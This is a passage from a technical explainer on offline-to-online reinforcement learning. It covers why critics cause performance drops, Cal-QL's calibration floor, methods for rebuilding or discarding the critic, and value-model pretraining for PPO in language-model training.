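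With c = 1, the changes to w and b would cancel out on the way back, and the agent would forget nothing. Wołczyk and colleagues found that forgetting increased as c got smaller. A smaller c makes the two trips look more alike to the agent. Forgetting also increased with the distance to the apple, because the agent took longer to reach the return trip.

### Which causes can reach language models

Since SFT and standard DPO leave no critic to inherit, only some of the causes above can affect a language model.

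| Cause of the fall | Needs a pessimistic critic | Needs an inherited critic | Possible after SFT or DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training corrects one low value before the others | Yes | Yes | No |
| Downward spiral | Yes, according to the usual explanation, but IQL also spirals | Yes | No |
| Overestimates in unfamiliar states | No | Yes | Not by inheritance; a new value model in PPO can make its own errors |
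| Skills decay in states the new data doesn't include | No | No | Yes, with PPO or GRPO |

A value model in PPO can start with poor estimates and misdirect early training. Those errors come from too little suitable training, so a remedy designed for deliberately pessimistic estimates may not help. GRPO has no value model, so only the last row of the table applies to it.

It isn't obvious what counts as a late state for a language model. In ordinary training on single prompts, the model writes complete responses from the first batch, so it doesn't have to master the beginning before it sees the end. The nearest equivalents are probably kinds of prompt that the online stage leaves out and the later steps of a long task with tools, which the model reaches only if the earlier steps succeed. Wołczyk and colleagues tested neither case and studied no model with over a billion parameters. They found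 no clear relationship between size and forgetting among their small robot-control networks, although earlier work on supervised learning had suggested that larger networks forget less.

### Telling the causes apart in a run

Each cause should leave different signs, so a developer can check for them separately:

- If online training is correcting low values unevenly, the critic's estimates start far below the actual returns and rise sharply while performance falls.
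- In a downward spiral, estimates sink on the new data, and error grows on the old recordings while staying small on the new data. The developer needs to keep some old recordings for this test, even if the agent no longer trains on them.
- To check for harmful values in unfamiliar states, a developer can freeze the critic and train only the policy, as Yu and Zhang did. If performance still falls, the existing values are enough to cause it.
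- To check for decaying skills, a developer can start the agent in late states. Wołczyk and colleagues did this in NetHack with 200 saved games for each of two levels, each beginning where the rule-based program had first entered the level.

These checks won't always give a clear answer. Cho and colleagues tested directly for mistaken switches in CQL agents trained without old data. At each sampled state, they compared an action from the current policy with one from the starting policy. They counted a switch as mistaken if the current critic rated the new action higher but the critic from the end of the run rated the old one higher.

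On four tasks, the share of mistakes sometimes rose without a collapse, and performance sometimes collapsed without a clear rise in mistakes. The size of the critic's updates did not predict collapse any better, and slowing the critic's changes did not prevent it. The test used only three runs per task and assumed the final critic was right, so critic errors may still contribute. But low values and mistaken switches don't explain every fall.

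*Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) rules out a more mundane cause, the optimizer. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps running averages of past gradients, and after offline training those averages reflect the old data. The paper found that resetting them just before online training made no difference in any of six settings where the agent had discarded its old data and continued to imitate its new data.

### Measuring the fall

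The simplest measure of the decline is the drop from the starting score to the lowest score. Cho and colleagues record the lowest success rate in the first 100,000 online steps. They separately average the success rate over the last 50,000 of 400,000 steps, so a good final result doesn't hide an early collapse. Infrequent tests can easily miss a short dip. Zhou and colleagues tested their agents every 2,000 steps during the first 50,000.

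Frequent testing has its own problem, because the lowest of many noisy scores usually underestimates the policy's true success rate. If that rate stays at 50% and a developer tests the policy 50 times with 20 attempts each, the worst result will average around 25%. Running more attempts per test reduces this error, as does repeating the test at the apparent low point.

*Cumulative regret* adds up how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy over the whole of online training:

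Reg(K) = E Σ [V*(s) − V^π_k(s)], summed over rounds k = 1 to K

V* is the value of the best policy, and V^π_k is the value of the agent's policy in round k, both averaged over starting states. Nakamoto and colleagues report the average per step on a normalized scale where 1 is the worst result. These are some of their figures for the pick-and-place task and for Adroit's pen-turning task:

| Task | Method | Score before online training | Score after | Average regret |
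|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-place | CQL | 50 | 97 | 0.15 |
| Pick-and-place | IQL | 49 | 81 | 0.32 |
| Pen | CQL | 55 | 13 | 0.86 |
| Pen | IQL | 88 | 92 | 0.11 |

On pick-and-place, CQL had less than half of IQL's regret even though only CQL's performance fell, because it recovered and then improved further. Regret is a good measure if failed attempts are about equally harmful, but if a brief period of bad behaviour could break the robot, the lowest score matters more.

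Recovery time is the number of steps until performance returns to its starting level. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), online training with IQL lowered performance in most of the simulated environments. When the researchers extended training on Hopper to a million steps, performance dropped sharply, recovered, and finished above its starting level. The shorter run ended before performance recovered, so it would have made unlearning look like forgetting.

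A score can also fall sharply when the policy has barely changed. If a task rewards only exact success, a slightly different grip can turn most successes into failures. Zhou and colleagues argue that some early dip may therefore be unavoidable without old data. They also measure the KL divergence between the starting policy and the current one, separately on old recordings and on states the agent meets online. A large divergence on the old recordings can be harmless. AntMaze recordings cover almost the whole maze, while the online task has a single goal, so the agent can forget some routes and still reach it.

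Conversely, a recovered score doesn't mean that the original skill survived. In the four-job robot experiment, the agent eventually relearned to push the object around the wall, but it never again gave the original actions their earlier probability. It had learned a different solution. Wołczyk and colleagues therefore also compare the agent with one trained from scratch:

Forward transfer = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

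A is the pretrained agent's average success rate throughout online training, and A₀ is the same average for the agent trained from scratch. If they are 0.6 and 0.5, forward transfer is 0.2. A value of zero means pretraining saved no time, even if the final score is high. In the robot experiments, forward transfer on the pretrained tasks was fairly low when the agent had to learn one new task first, and it shrank further as the researchers added more new tasks.

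## Calibrating the value function before going online

If pessimistic values cause part of the fall, a developer can try to correct them before the agent acts online. Nakamoto and colleagues designed Cal-QL to do this. It changes one line of CQL, so understanding it requires knowing CQL's training objective.

### Why CQL's values sink

During offline training, CQL adjusts the critic to make this quantity as small as possible:

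α · (E_π[Q(s, a)] − E_D[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E_D[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

target = r + γ · E_π[Q̄(s′, a′)]

All the states come from the dataset D. E_D averages over the recorded actions, and E_π averages over the actions the current policy would take in the same states. Q̄ is a slowly changing copy of the critic that keeps the target steady.

The squared term is ordinary bootstrapping, which pulls the estimate for each recorded action towards its target. The term in brackets adds pessimism by lowering the values of the policy's actions and raising those of the recorded ones, and α sets the strength of both effects. The two effects cancel out if the policy chooses every action exactly as often as it appears in the data.

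They don't cancel for rare actions. Suppose the critic were a table with a separate entry for every state and action. With the target held fixed, the objective would then be smallest at

Q(s, a) = target − α · (π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1)

Here π(a|s) is the policy's probability of choosing the action, and β(a|s) is the action's frequency in the data for that state. With α at 0.1, an action that makes up half of both the policy's choices and the data keeps its target value. An action that the policy chooses 10% of the time, but that makes up only 2% of the data, ends up 0.4 below its target. If the data doesn't contain the action, β is zero and the loss has no minimum. Training then keeps lowering the action's value, because there is no recorded reward to raise it again.

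In practice, the critic is a neural network, so low values spread from unrecorded actions to recorded ones in two ways. The network gives similar outputs for similar actions, so lowering the value of an unrecorded action also lowers the values of similar recorded ones. The target for a recorded step also includes the value of the policy's next action, which may be unrecorded and have a low value.

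Both effects are likely to be worse on a narrow dataset, which lacks most of the actions the policy might try. In broad data, recorded rewards constrain more of the values. Nakamoto and colleagues attribute the very low values they saw on narrow data to the network's approximation errors.

### Adding a floor

They call a critic *calibrated* with respect to a reference policy μ if, in every state in the dataset,

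E_π[Q(s, a)] ≥ V^μ(s)

V^μ(s) is the true value of the reference policy μ in state s. The critic may still underestimate the learned policy, but not so much that it appears worse than μ. If μ has a value of 0.5 in some state and the learned policy has a value of 0.8, an average estimate between 0.5 and 0.8 for the learned policy is both pessimistic and calibrated.

Cal-QL enforces this by replacing E_π[Q(s, a)], the push-down term, with

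E_π[max(Q(s, a), V^μ(s))]

While an estimate is above V^μ(s), the maximum equals the estimate, and training lowers it as before. Once the estimate is below V^μ(s), the maximum is V^μ(s), a fixed number, so the new term stops lowering the estimate. It doesn't raise the estimate back up, and updates for similar actions can still pull the estimate below V^μ(s). Nakamoto and colleagues therefore can't guarantee calibration for every state and action, but they report that it held on average over the states in their data.

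The reference policy is whatever produced the recordings, so its value is easy to estimate. For each recorded step, Cal-QL adds up the discounted rewards from that step to the end of the same attempt. If the robot succeeded 20 steps later and γ is 0.99, the floor is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The estimate involves no bootstrapping, so the critic's errors can't affect it, but it is noisy because it uses a single attempt instead of an average. In a task that rewards only success, a failed attempt gives a floor of zero, which only prevents negative values.

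The code in the paper's appendix applies the floor only to the values of actions sampled from the policy. It also pushes down the values of uniformly random actions, without a floor. This fits the definition, which concerns only the policy's own actions.

Cal-QL keeps the same objective during online training, so the agent remains pessimistic. But in the pick-and-place task, Nakamoto and colleagues reduced α from 5 to 0.5 for both CQL and Cal-QL when online training began.

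### How much protection the floor gives

In the earlier example, the agent abandoned a recorded action worth 0.8 for one worth 0.3, because the critic estimated the recorded action at only 0.1. If the recordings averaged a return of 0.5 from this state and Cal-QL kept the estimate for the recorded action at 0.5, the agent wouldn't switch when it discovered that the other action returns 0.3.

The agent would still prefer an action that returns 0.6 to the recorded action. If it again chose the recorded action nine times in ten before the switch and one time in ten after it, its average return would drop from 0.78 to 0.62. This drop is smaller than the earlier one from 0.75 to 0.35, but it lasts until the critic learns that the recorded action returns 0.8.

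So calibration protects the policy against actions worse than the reference, but not against those whose value falls between the reference's and the policy's own. A better reference narrows that gap. But if the floor rose above 0.8, the critic would overestimate the learned policy, which pessimism was meant to prevent.

### What the theory promises

Nakamoto and colleagues describe this trade-off by splitting cumulative regret into two sums over the rounds of online training:

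Reg(K) = E Σ [V*(s) − max Q_k(s, a)] + E Σ [max Q_k(s, a) − V^π_k(s)]

V* and V^π_k are again the true values of the best policy and of the agent's policy in round k, and Q_k is the critic in that round. The first sum, called miscalibration, is large when the critic's best estimate is far below what the best policy earns. The second sum, called overestimation, measures how far the critic's best estimate exceeds what the agent actually earns.

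If the best policy earns 1, the critic's highest estimate is 0.4 and the agent earns 0.7, miscalibration is 0.6 and overestimation is −0.3, which add up to a regret of 0.3. Subtracting 0.2 from every estimate would change miscalibration to 0.8 and overestimation to −0.5, but regret would stay at 0.3 because the agent would still choose the same actions. The split is useful because an algorithm can limit each part separately, using pessimism to keep overestimation small and calibration to keep miscalibration below V* − V^μ.

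From this they derive a bound, stated here in its informal version. With high probability, regret over K rounds grows no faster than the smaller of these two expressions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

- C · H · √(d · K · log|F|)
- K · E[V*(s) − V^μ(s)] + H · √(d_μ · K · log|F|)

H is the number of steps in an attempt, and |F| is the number of value functions the critic could represent. C measures how poorly the data covers the best policy's behaviour. Both d and d_μ measure the complexity of the learning problem, d for all pessimistic value functions and d_μ for those tied to the reference policy.

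The first expression grows with the square root of K, so with four times as many rounds, total regret doubles and average regret per round halves. The second includes the gap between the best policy and the reference, multiplied by K. The second is smaller when the recordings come from a nearly optimal policy, which is when calibration should help most. If the recordings are poor, the first expression applies. The first expression resembles an earlier bound for Hybrid RL, an algorithm that trains online from scratch with recordings mixed in, but its C is never larger than the one in that bound, because C covers only calibrated value functions.

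The proof covers an idealized algorithm that raises every low value directly to the floor. It also assumes that no candidate value function overestimates the policy used for comparison. Nakamoto and colleagues leave open how this assumption relates to CQL's actual objective. The bound is a reason to expect calibration to help, but we can't use it to predict how much calibration will help a neural network.

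### Results on eleven tasks

The main experiments covered 11 tasks with six random seeds each. The table shows average scores before and after online training, with the tasks grouped by type.

| Tasks | CQL | IQL | Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (4 tasks) | 47 → 90 | 56 → 74 | 47 → 95 |
| FrankaKitchen (3) | 47 → 53 | 48 → 53 | 42 → 76 |
| Adroit (3) | 28 → 57 | 45 → 75 | 39 → 96 |
| Pick-and-place from images (1) | 50 → 97 | 49 → 81 | 49 → 99 |
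| All 11 | 42 → 71 | 50 → 69 | 44 → 90 |
| Average regret | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

Cal-QL had the highest final score on nine tasks and the lowest regret on eight. Most of its lead over CQL comes from the kitchen and robot hand tasks. The lead is small in the mazes, where the standard recordings are diverse and CQL didn't unlearn. Pen-turning accounts for a large part of the difference, because CQL's score collapsed there while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. Without that task, Cal-QL would still have a clear lead, with a final average of 90 against CQL's 77.

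Removing pessimism abruptly worked less well. The agents that fell from 42 to 29 were trained offline with CQL, then switched to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm with no pessimism, with old recordings still in their training batches. Their average regret was 0.69, but results varied by task. In the two medium-sized mazes, they reached 98, the same as CQL. In the two large mazes and two of the kitchen tasks, they started with scores between 21 and 71 and finished with 0 or 1.

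### When the floor matters

In the medium-sized AntMaze with narrow recordings, where CQL's performance dropped and never recovered, Cal-QL showed no unlearning when it went online. Nakamoto and colleagues tracked how often the floor was active. With the diverse recordings it almost never was, because CQL's values were already above the reference. The two algorithms performed about equally well there. The floor was active far more often with the narrow recordings. This is good evidence that the floor made the difference, since the algorithms are otherwise identical.

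Nakamoto and colleagues also tested whether the floor has to come directly from observed returns. In FrankaKitchen, they trained a separate network to predict those returns and used its predictions as the floor. Performance barely changed. Small errors in the floor therefore seem harmless, at least when a network can learn it from complete recorded attempts.

The results on simulated running and walking robots are less favourable to Cal-QL. Across 15 datasets, plain CQL's average score rose from 66 to 96 and Cal-QL's from 60 to 90. Average regret was 0.12 for CQL and 0.17 for Cal-QL. Cal-QL also had higher regret on each of the three datasets that contain only an expert's behaviour, where calibration should in theory have helped because the data are narrow and the reference policy is good.

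The floor may be part of the reason. The recordings in these datasets don't run to a natural end, so Nakamoto and colleagues couldn't add up the rewards to get the reference value. They estimated it with a bootstrapped network instead, which can introduce errors that observed returns don't have. These tasks also reward the robot at every step, which may give CQL enough information to keep its values on a sensible scale.

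### Where later tests found Cal-QL insufficient

Nakamoto and colleagues kept Cal-QL's pessimism during online training. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) tested whether Cal-QL's critic also works with a different online algorithm, SAC. They filled half of each batch with offline data and collected 5,000 steps from the offline policy before updating anything. When they switched to SAC, performance still dropped in three of the four environments where they used Cal-QL. This doesn't contradict the original results, because Cal-QL wasn't designed for a switch to SAC, but it shows that a calibrated critic won't necessarily work with every online algorithm.

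More data of the same kind didn't solve the problem either. In two environments, de Lara and Shkurti collected larger and larger datasets from a policy that succeeded 70% of the time. Even when a dataset was large enough to learn an optimal policy, SAC quickly unlearned what the agents had learned offline.

Calibration doesn't remove the need for old data. Zhou and colleagues found that Cal-QL's values still spiral downwards without it. Cho and colleagues found that adjusting the strength of Cal-QL's pessimism when old data is absent reduced the early collapse in two large mazes, but not reliably elsewhere.

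The results also depend on the dataset and the reward. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* tested Cal-QL on two FrankaKitchen tasks where Nakamoto and colleagues had seen large improvements. With new datasets the researchers had collected online, Cal-QL's performance didn't improve and even got worse. They suspected their binary reward, and online training went better when they replaced it with an accumulated reward in one of the tasks. This would make sense if the floor was part of the problem, because recordings that earn no reward have an observed return of zero. But a richer reward also helps the critic in other ways, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

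The evidence is mixed on whether offline training is worth the effort. RLPD, an online algorithm, starts from scratch and fills half of each batch with old recordings. When Nakamoto and colleagues gave Cal-QL the same network design as RLPD and 20 critic updates per online step, it generally matched or exceeded RLPD's final performance with less regret in a three-seed comparison. Zhou and colleagues later found that RLPD outperformed Cal-QL in three environments.

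*Actor-Critic without Actor* (2025) reports a similar result for another algorithm that skips offline training. The algorithm matched or beat Cal-QL on a range of mediocre datasets, with two value networks instead of ten. However, such algorithms have to start with an untrained policy. This is a minor problem in a simulator, but it may mean thousands of clumsy attempts on a real robot.

### Repairing the order of the values

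Cal-QL corrects the scale of the critic's values, but the policy depends on how those values rank actions, so several groups have tried to make the critic's ranking match the offline policy's.

Yu and Zhang discard the offline values and build new ones from the policy. Their method relies on a property of SAC, which rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. For a given critic, SAC's ideal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), if the setting that controls randomness is 1. Solving this for Q gives

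Q(s, a) = log π₀(a|s) + Z(s)

where π₀ is the offline policy and Z(s) is a number for each state that doesn't depend on the action. Suppose the policy chooses action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and Z is 3. The new values are 2.89 for A and 0.70 for B. SAC's ideal policy for these values is again 90% A and 10% B, so the critic initially gives the policy no reason to change. Yu and Zhang learn Z from the offline data by bootstrapping. During online training, they keep log π₀ fixed and let the rest of the formula depend on the action as well, so that the critic can learn to prefer something new.

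Yu and Zhang tested this on 15 datasets of simulated running and walking robots, with 100,000 online steps. Their agents' average score rose by 19 points to 83. The strongest alternative, CQL combined with balanced replay, started higher and rose by 13 points to 82. Yu and Zhang's agents showed a clear initial drop on only one dataset.

The fixed log π₀ also penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, and that penalty alone could have prevented the drops. Yu and Zhang tested this on Hopper with two variants that kept the penalty but used the offline critic. Performance fell clearly in both, so replacing the old values was necessary on Hopper.

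De Lara and Shkurti, however, describe the published results as unstable and worse in regret than CQL followed by SAC. In Yu and Zhang's own totals, their method beats that combination in both final score and improvement, but they don't report regret.

Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024) also rebuild the critic in *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*, but they use the recorded rewards as well as the policy. They first hold the offline policy fixed and train the critic on the old data without pessimism. Leaving out pessimism is safer here than at the start of offline training, because the finished policy mostly chooses actions that the data covers.

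The new critic has roughly the right scale, but it may still rate some other action above the one the policy prefers. When Luo and colleagues started online training from such a critic, performance fell sharply and didn't recover. This suggests that a critic with the right scale can still cause training to fail if it ranks actions incorrectly.

Their remedy is to trust the value of the policy's preferred action, a*, and limit all the others:

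Q′(s, a) = min(Q(s, a), Q(s, a*) − τ · [log π₀(a*|s) − log π₀(a|s)])

τ is the SAC setting for randomness. Say the preferred action has a value of 0.8, and the critic gives 0.9 to an action that the policy is six times less likely to choose. With τ at 0.1, the limit is 0.8 − 0.1 × log 6, or about 0.62, so the value drops from 0.9 to 0.62. Values already below their limit stay as they are. During online training, a penalty also holds the policy close to the best version found so far.

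Luo and colleagues compared Cal-QL with versions of their method for three online algorithms in the simplest AntMaze, after 200,000 online steps. TD3 is another standard online algorithm with a critic.

| Method | Standard recordings | Diverse recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 81 → 97 | 24 → 71 |
| Rebuilt critic, then SAC | 93 → 94 | 44 → 80 |
| Rebuilt critic, then TD3 | 93 → 96 | 38 → 52 |
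| Rebuilt critic, then PPO | 77 → 98 | 56 → 86 |

With the standard recordings, all four finished within five points of each other. With the diverse ones, the SAC and PPO versions finished higher than Cal-QL, but they also started higher, and Cal-QL improved the most. So the table doesn't show that rebuilding the critic is better than calibrating it. The advantage of rebuilding is that it can start from almost any offline algorithm, while Cal-QL has to be used from the beginning.

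De Lara and Shkurti's own method, SMAC, shapes the critic during offline training. It trains a separate model to estimate which direction of change would make an action more typical of the successful recordings. SMAC then requires the critic's values to rise in that direction. Away from the data, the values therefore rise towards the recorded actions, whereas CQL pushes them down without regard to direction.

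SMAC agents moved to SAC without a drop in performance in all six tasks tested. Their regret averaged 0.03 on a scale where 0 is the lowest regret observed in each task and 1 the highest. Agents trained with Cal-QL, or with CQL where observed returns weren't available, averaged 0.45. SMAC's offline training took about twice as long as Cal-QL's.

De Lara and Shkurti explain the difference by whether training has to pass through worse networks between the offline network and the final one. To test this, they blended the weights of the two networks in varying proportions. The blends scored worse than either network in cases where performance had dropped online, while in the other cases scores rose steadily from the offline network to the final one. This pattern is consistent with their explanation, but it doesn't prove that passing through worse networks caused the drop, because real training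 doesn't follow a straight line between the two networks.

### Discarding the critic

The simplest alternative is to keep the offline policy and train a new critic online. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only*, tested how useful the old critic is. They used Cal-QL to train a HalfCheetah policy that scored 48. Then they began online training with either Cal-QL's critic or one of three critics from an ordinary SAC run, saved when the agent scored 12, 42 and 52.

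All three SAC critics led to faster improvement and a higher final score than Cal-QL's critic. The critic from the weakest agent didn't match the policy, so performance dropped at first, but it recovered quickly and overtook the performance with Cal-QL's critic. After 500,000 online steps, Cal-QL's critic still underestimated the value of actions outside the offline data.

The comparison is limited because developers wouldn't normally have a SAC critic to borrow, since producing one takes online training, and because calibration had shown no advantage over plain CQL on HalfCheetah. But the result suggests that a floor can prevent extreme pessimism and still leave enough pessimism to slow later learning.

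PORL, the method Xiao and colleagues propose, starts with a randomly initialized critic. At first, the policy stays frozen and collects online data, occasionally taking a random action for variety, while the critic trains on that data 16 times per step. The policy starts to learn only after this phase. Without it, the random critic misdirected the policy, and training failed completely on difficult tasks. Collecting 5,000 steps of data first helped, but the best results required more.

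PORL was competitive with methods that inherit a critic, but its performance could still drop at first when the starting policy was weak. Cho and colleagues later listed it among the methods whose performance can drop more than Cal-QL's early on.

*Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the offline critic and adds a new one. It trains the new critic on the offline data and some initial online data, while leaving the offline policy and the offline critic unchanged. Online training then begins with a critic that has already adapted to the current policy.

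The choice between these repairs depends mainly on what remains from offline training. Cal-QL is the easiest to add for a developer who already uses CQL, has recordings that run to the end of each attempt, and can keep both the recordings and the pessimism during online training. If the online algorithm will be plain SAC, the evidence favours a method that also orders the values correctly. No method is best in every environment, so *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the algorithm as one more setting to choose by testing candidates.

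A policy trained by imitation has no critic to calibrate. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) studies this case, which includes large robot models trained on broad collections of demonstrations to follow written instructions. Yu and Zhang's reconstruction can work here if the policy gives probabilities for its actions and the recordings include rewards. PORL needs only the policy, and Xiao and colleagues used it successfully on three manipulation tasks with policies trained only by imitation.

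## Preparing the value model in language-model training

SFT and DPO don't train a critic, so developers who want to run PPO must create one before online training. They usually copy an existing network, either the reward model or the language model itself, and train the copy to predict the final score. Unlike CQL, this process doesn't deliberately make the critic pessimistic. But the critic's initial predictions can be badly wrong, and these errors can make a good SFT model much worse.

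### How PPO judges each token

A response earns one reward, but PPO needs an advantage for each of its tokens. It usually computes these with *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, tested on simulated walking robots. GAE starts from the temporal-difference error at each step:

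δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

With γ at 1 and no reward until the end, as is usual for language models, δ before the last token is just the change in the value estimate when the model adds a token. The advantage of a token is its own δ plus all the later ones, with less weight on those further away:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ · δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · δₜ₊₂ + …

The developer chooses λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1. Rearranging the formula makes its effect easier to see. If n more tokens follow this one and the response then earns a reward of R, the advantage is

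Aₜ = (1 − λ) · [V(sₜ₊₁) + λ · V(sₜ₊₂) + … + λⁿ⁻¹ · V(sₜ₊ₙ)] + λⁿ · R − V(sₜ)

Everything before the final − V(sₜ) is an estimate of the return after choosing this token, computed as a weighted average of later value estimates and the actual reward. With λ at 1, all the weight is on the reward, and the advantage is R − V(sₜ). A lower λ moves weight to the value estimates, which is called bootstrapping. This reduces noise, because R also depends on every later token, including mistakes unrelated to this one, but it makes the advantage depend more on the value model's accuracy.

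Language-model developers adopted 0.95, a common default in robot control, for λ in generalized advantage estimation. But 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006, so when 100 tokens remain, the actual reward makes up only about 0.6% of the estimated return, and the value model supplies the rest.

### Low scores for unfinished answers

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) ran PPO with this default on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasons at length before answering. Soon after training began, the model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The reward came from an automatic check of the final answer, which is unlikely to favour short responses, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages.

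The value model started as a copy of a reward model, which was common practice. Both networks read text and output a number, but a reward model learns to score only finished responses. It tends to score an unfinished response lower the less complete it is. A value model should predict how the response will score once it is finished. If the language model solves a problem half the time, the correct value before the first token is halfway between the rewards for right and wrong answers.

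The copied estimates rise as the response gets longer, so δ is positive for most tokens, and these small errors add up. Suppose a response has 200 tokens and the estimate rises by 0.005 with each one. With λ at 0.95, an early token gets an advantage of about 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.1, whether the final answer is right or wrong. Ten tokens before the end, the same rise adds only 0.04, and the actual reward has a weight of 60%. Yuan and colleagues found in their own run that advantages were more inflated for earlier tokens. They concluded that this inflation made the model favour early tokens and write less.

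### When a wrong value estimate cancels out

An inflated advantage doesn't necessarily change what the model learns. Suppose that partway through a problem, the model continues reasoning with probability p and otherwise answers immediately. On average, training changes its preference for continuing in proportion to

p(1 − p) · [(estimated return of continuing − b) − (estimated return of answering − b)]

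Here b is the *baseline*, the value estimate V(s) that PPO subtracts from both, and it cancels out. If continuing leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and answering immediately does so 40% of the time, then with p at 0.5 and rewards of 1 and 0, the result is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 for any b. Schulman and colleagues prove more generally that subtracting any function of the state and the earlier actions does not change the expected update, because the subtracted number is the same whichever action comes next.

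With λ at 1, the value model affects the advantage only through this baseline, so even a very bad value model causes no systematic error. It can still add a lot of noise, because the baseline's effect cancels only on average over many samples.

With a lower λ, value estimates also appear in the estimated returns, where they don't cancel. If the model answers immediately, there are no later states, so the estimated return is the actual reward, which averages 0.4. If it continues for hundreds of tokens, the estimated return consists almost entirely of the values of the next few dozen states. A value model copied from the reward model might give those unfinished responses 0.1. The result is then 0.25 × (0.1 − 0.4) = −0.075, so training makes the model more likely to answer immediately, even though continuing is twice as likely to succeed.

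Responses get shorter because the value model scores an unfinished response below a finished one. Inflated early advantages alone are a less exact explanation, because a bonus shared by every possible token would cancel on average.

The same reasoning contradicts Yuan and colleagues' claim that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy update even when λ is below 1. Their derivation drops the baseline V(sₜ) but leaves value estimates inside the returns, so the claim holds only at λ = 1. Schulman and colleagues point out that a lower λ introduces bias whenever the value function is inaccurate.

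### Training the value model before the policy

The method that Yuan and colleagues propose, *value-calibrated PPO* (VC-PPO), makes two changes. The first is value pretraining:

1. Freeze the policy, for example the SFT model, and keep sampling responses from it.
2. Train the value model to predict each response's final reward from every position in the response. This amounts to using λ = 1 for its targets.
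3. Stop when the value model's error has levelled off, save it, and start PPO from there.

The error fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the quick phase as matching the range of the rewards, and the slow phase as learning which tokens make success more likely.

VC-PPO also uses separate λ settings for the policy and the value model. In ordinary PPO, the value model's training target is the same weighted average that appears in the advantage. At λ = 0.95, the target for an early token is almost entirely the value model's own output, so the actual reward barely corrects the model. VC-PPO sets λ to 1 for the value model, which then trains on the reward itself, and keeps a lower λ for the policy to limit noise.

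*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added further changes to VC-PPO and removed them one at a time. Both groups tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for secondary-school students. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The runs in the VC-PPO column had a context limit of about 8,000 tokens. DAPO is an improved version of GRPO.

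| Training method | VC-PPO experiments | VAPO experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method without value pretraining | not reported | 11 |
| Full method without separate λ | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| No value model | 35.8 (GRPO) | 50 (DAPO) |

These scores are now out of date. By October 2026, *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had reported a 35-billion-parameter model scoring above 90% on AIME 2024, both with and without a critic. But the differences between the rows are still informative. Removing value pretraining from VAPO lowered its score by 49 points, more than removing any other component, and brought back the collapse. In VC-PPO, pretraining the value model stopped responses from becoming shorter. Since value pretraining leaves the starting policy unchanged, these results are strong evidence that the value model caused the collapse.

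The results without separate λ settings probably measure different things. The 29.4 in the VC-PPO column matches a run with λ at 1 for both networks, so it mainly shows how much noisier advantages hurt the policy. Yue and colleagues say their result dropped to 33 because the reward faded before it reached early tokens, which happens when the value model's λ is too low.

Yuan and colleagues also varied λ for the policy while keeping it at 1 for the value model. The scores were 34.3 at λ = 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1. So once the value model was reasonably accurate, some bootstrapping helped the policy, even though it introduces bias.

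How long to pretrain is less clear. Value models pretrained for 50, 100 and 150 steps led to AIME scores of 20.6, 30.1 and 25.1. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the value model overfits after 100 steps. But they measured all three after only 100 steps of PPO, and 150 steps of pretraining led to slightly better results than 100 on programming problems. These results support pretraining for more than 50 steps but are weak evidence for stopping at 100.

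VC-PPO's advantage over GRPO was also limited to mathematics, which made up most of the training data. With a 16,000-token limit, VC-PPO scored 48.8 on AIME, compared with 38.9 for GRPO. On science questions and programming problems, the two scored within a point of each other.

Yue and colleagues also made the policy's λ depend on the length l of the response:

λ = 1 − 1 / (α · l)

With their α of 0.05, λ is 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The reward then noticeably affects roughly the last 5% of the tokens, instead of the last 20 or so regardless of length. This change added 15 points. Shen and colleagues use the same formula with α at 1.5. At that setting, the reward still has a weight of about 0.5 at the first token of a long response, so their recipe relies much less on bootstrapping.

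### How this compares with Cal-QL

Value pretraining and Cal-QL both use observed returns to put value estimates on the right scale before the policy starts to change, but they correct different errors.

| | Cal-QL | Value pretraining for PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | Deliberate pessimism about actions outside the data | A starting network trained for a different purpose |
| What the error depends on | The action | The position in the response |
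| How it misleads the policy | The policy looks for the highest Q-value and finds a worse action whose value training has already corrected | Value estimates replace the reward, so continuing looks worse than stopping |
| Source of the returns | Old recordings | New responses from the frozen policy |
| Correction | A floor, which only stops values from sinking too low | Regression, which corrects errors in both directions |

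A PPO value model estimates the value of states, not actions, so the policy can't search it for an action with an inflated value. PPO only adjusts the probabilities of tokens that the language model has sampled. Cal-QL's floor would have no effect here, because PPO's value loss contains no term that pushes values down.

The closest match in robotics is PORL, which also freezes the policy and trains a new critic on fresh data. Zhou and colleagues' warm-up also begins by collecting data with the pretrained policy. So PPO can use the general advice to fit the critic to the starting policy before changing that policy, but Cal-QL's specific remedy does not apply.

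Pretraining the value model also doesn't protect skills that go unpracticed during online training. Wołczyk and colleagues' NetHack agent lost most of its ability even though its critic was pretrained.

### Measuring whether the critic is ready

Recent work mostly judges a value model by its *explained variance*:

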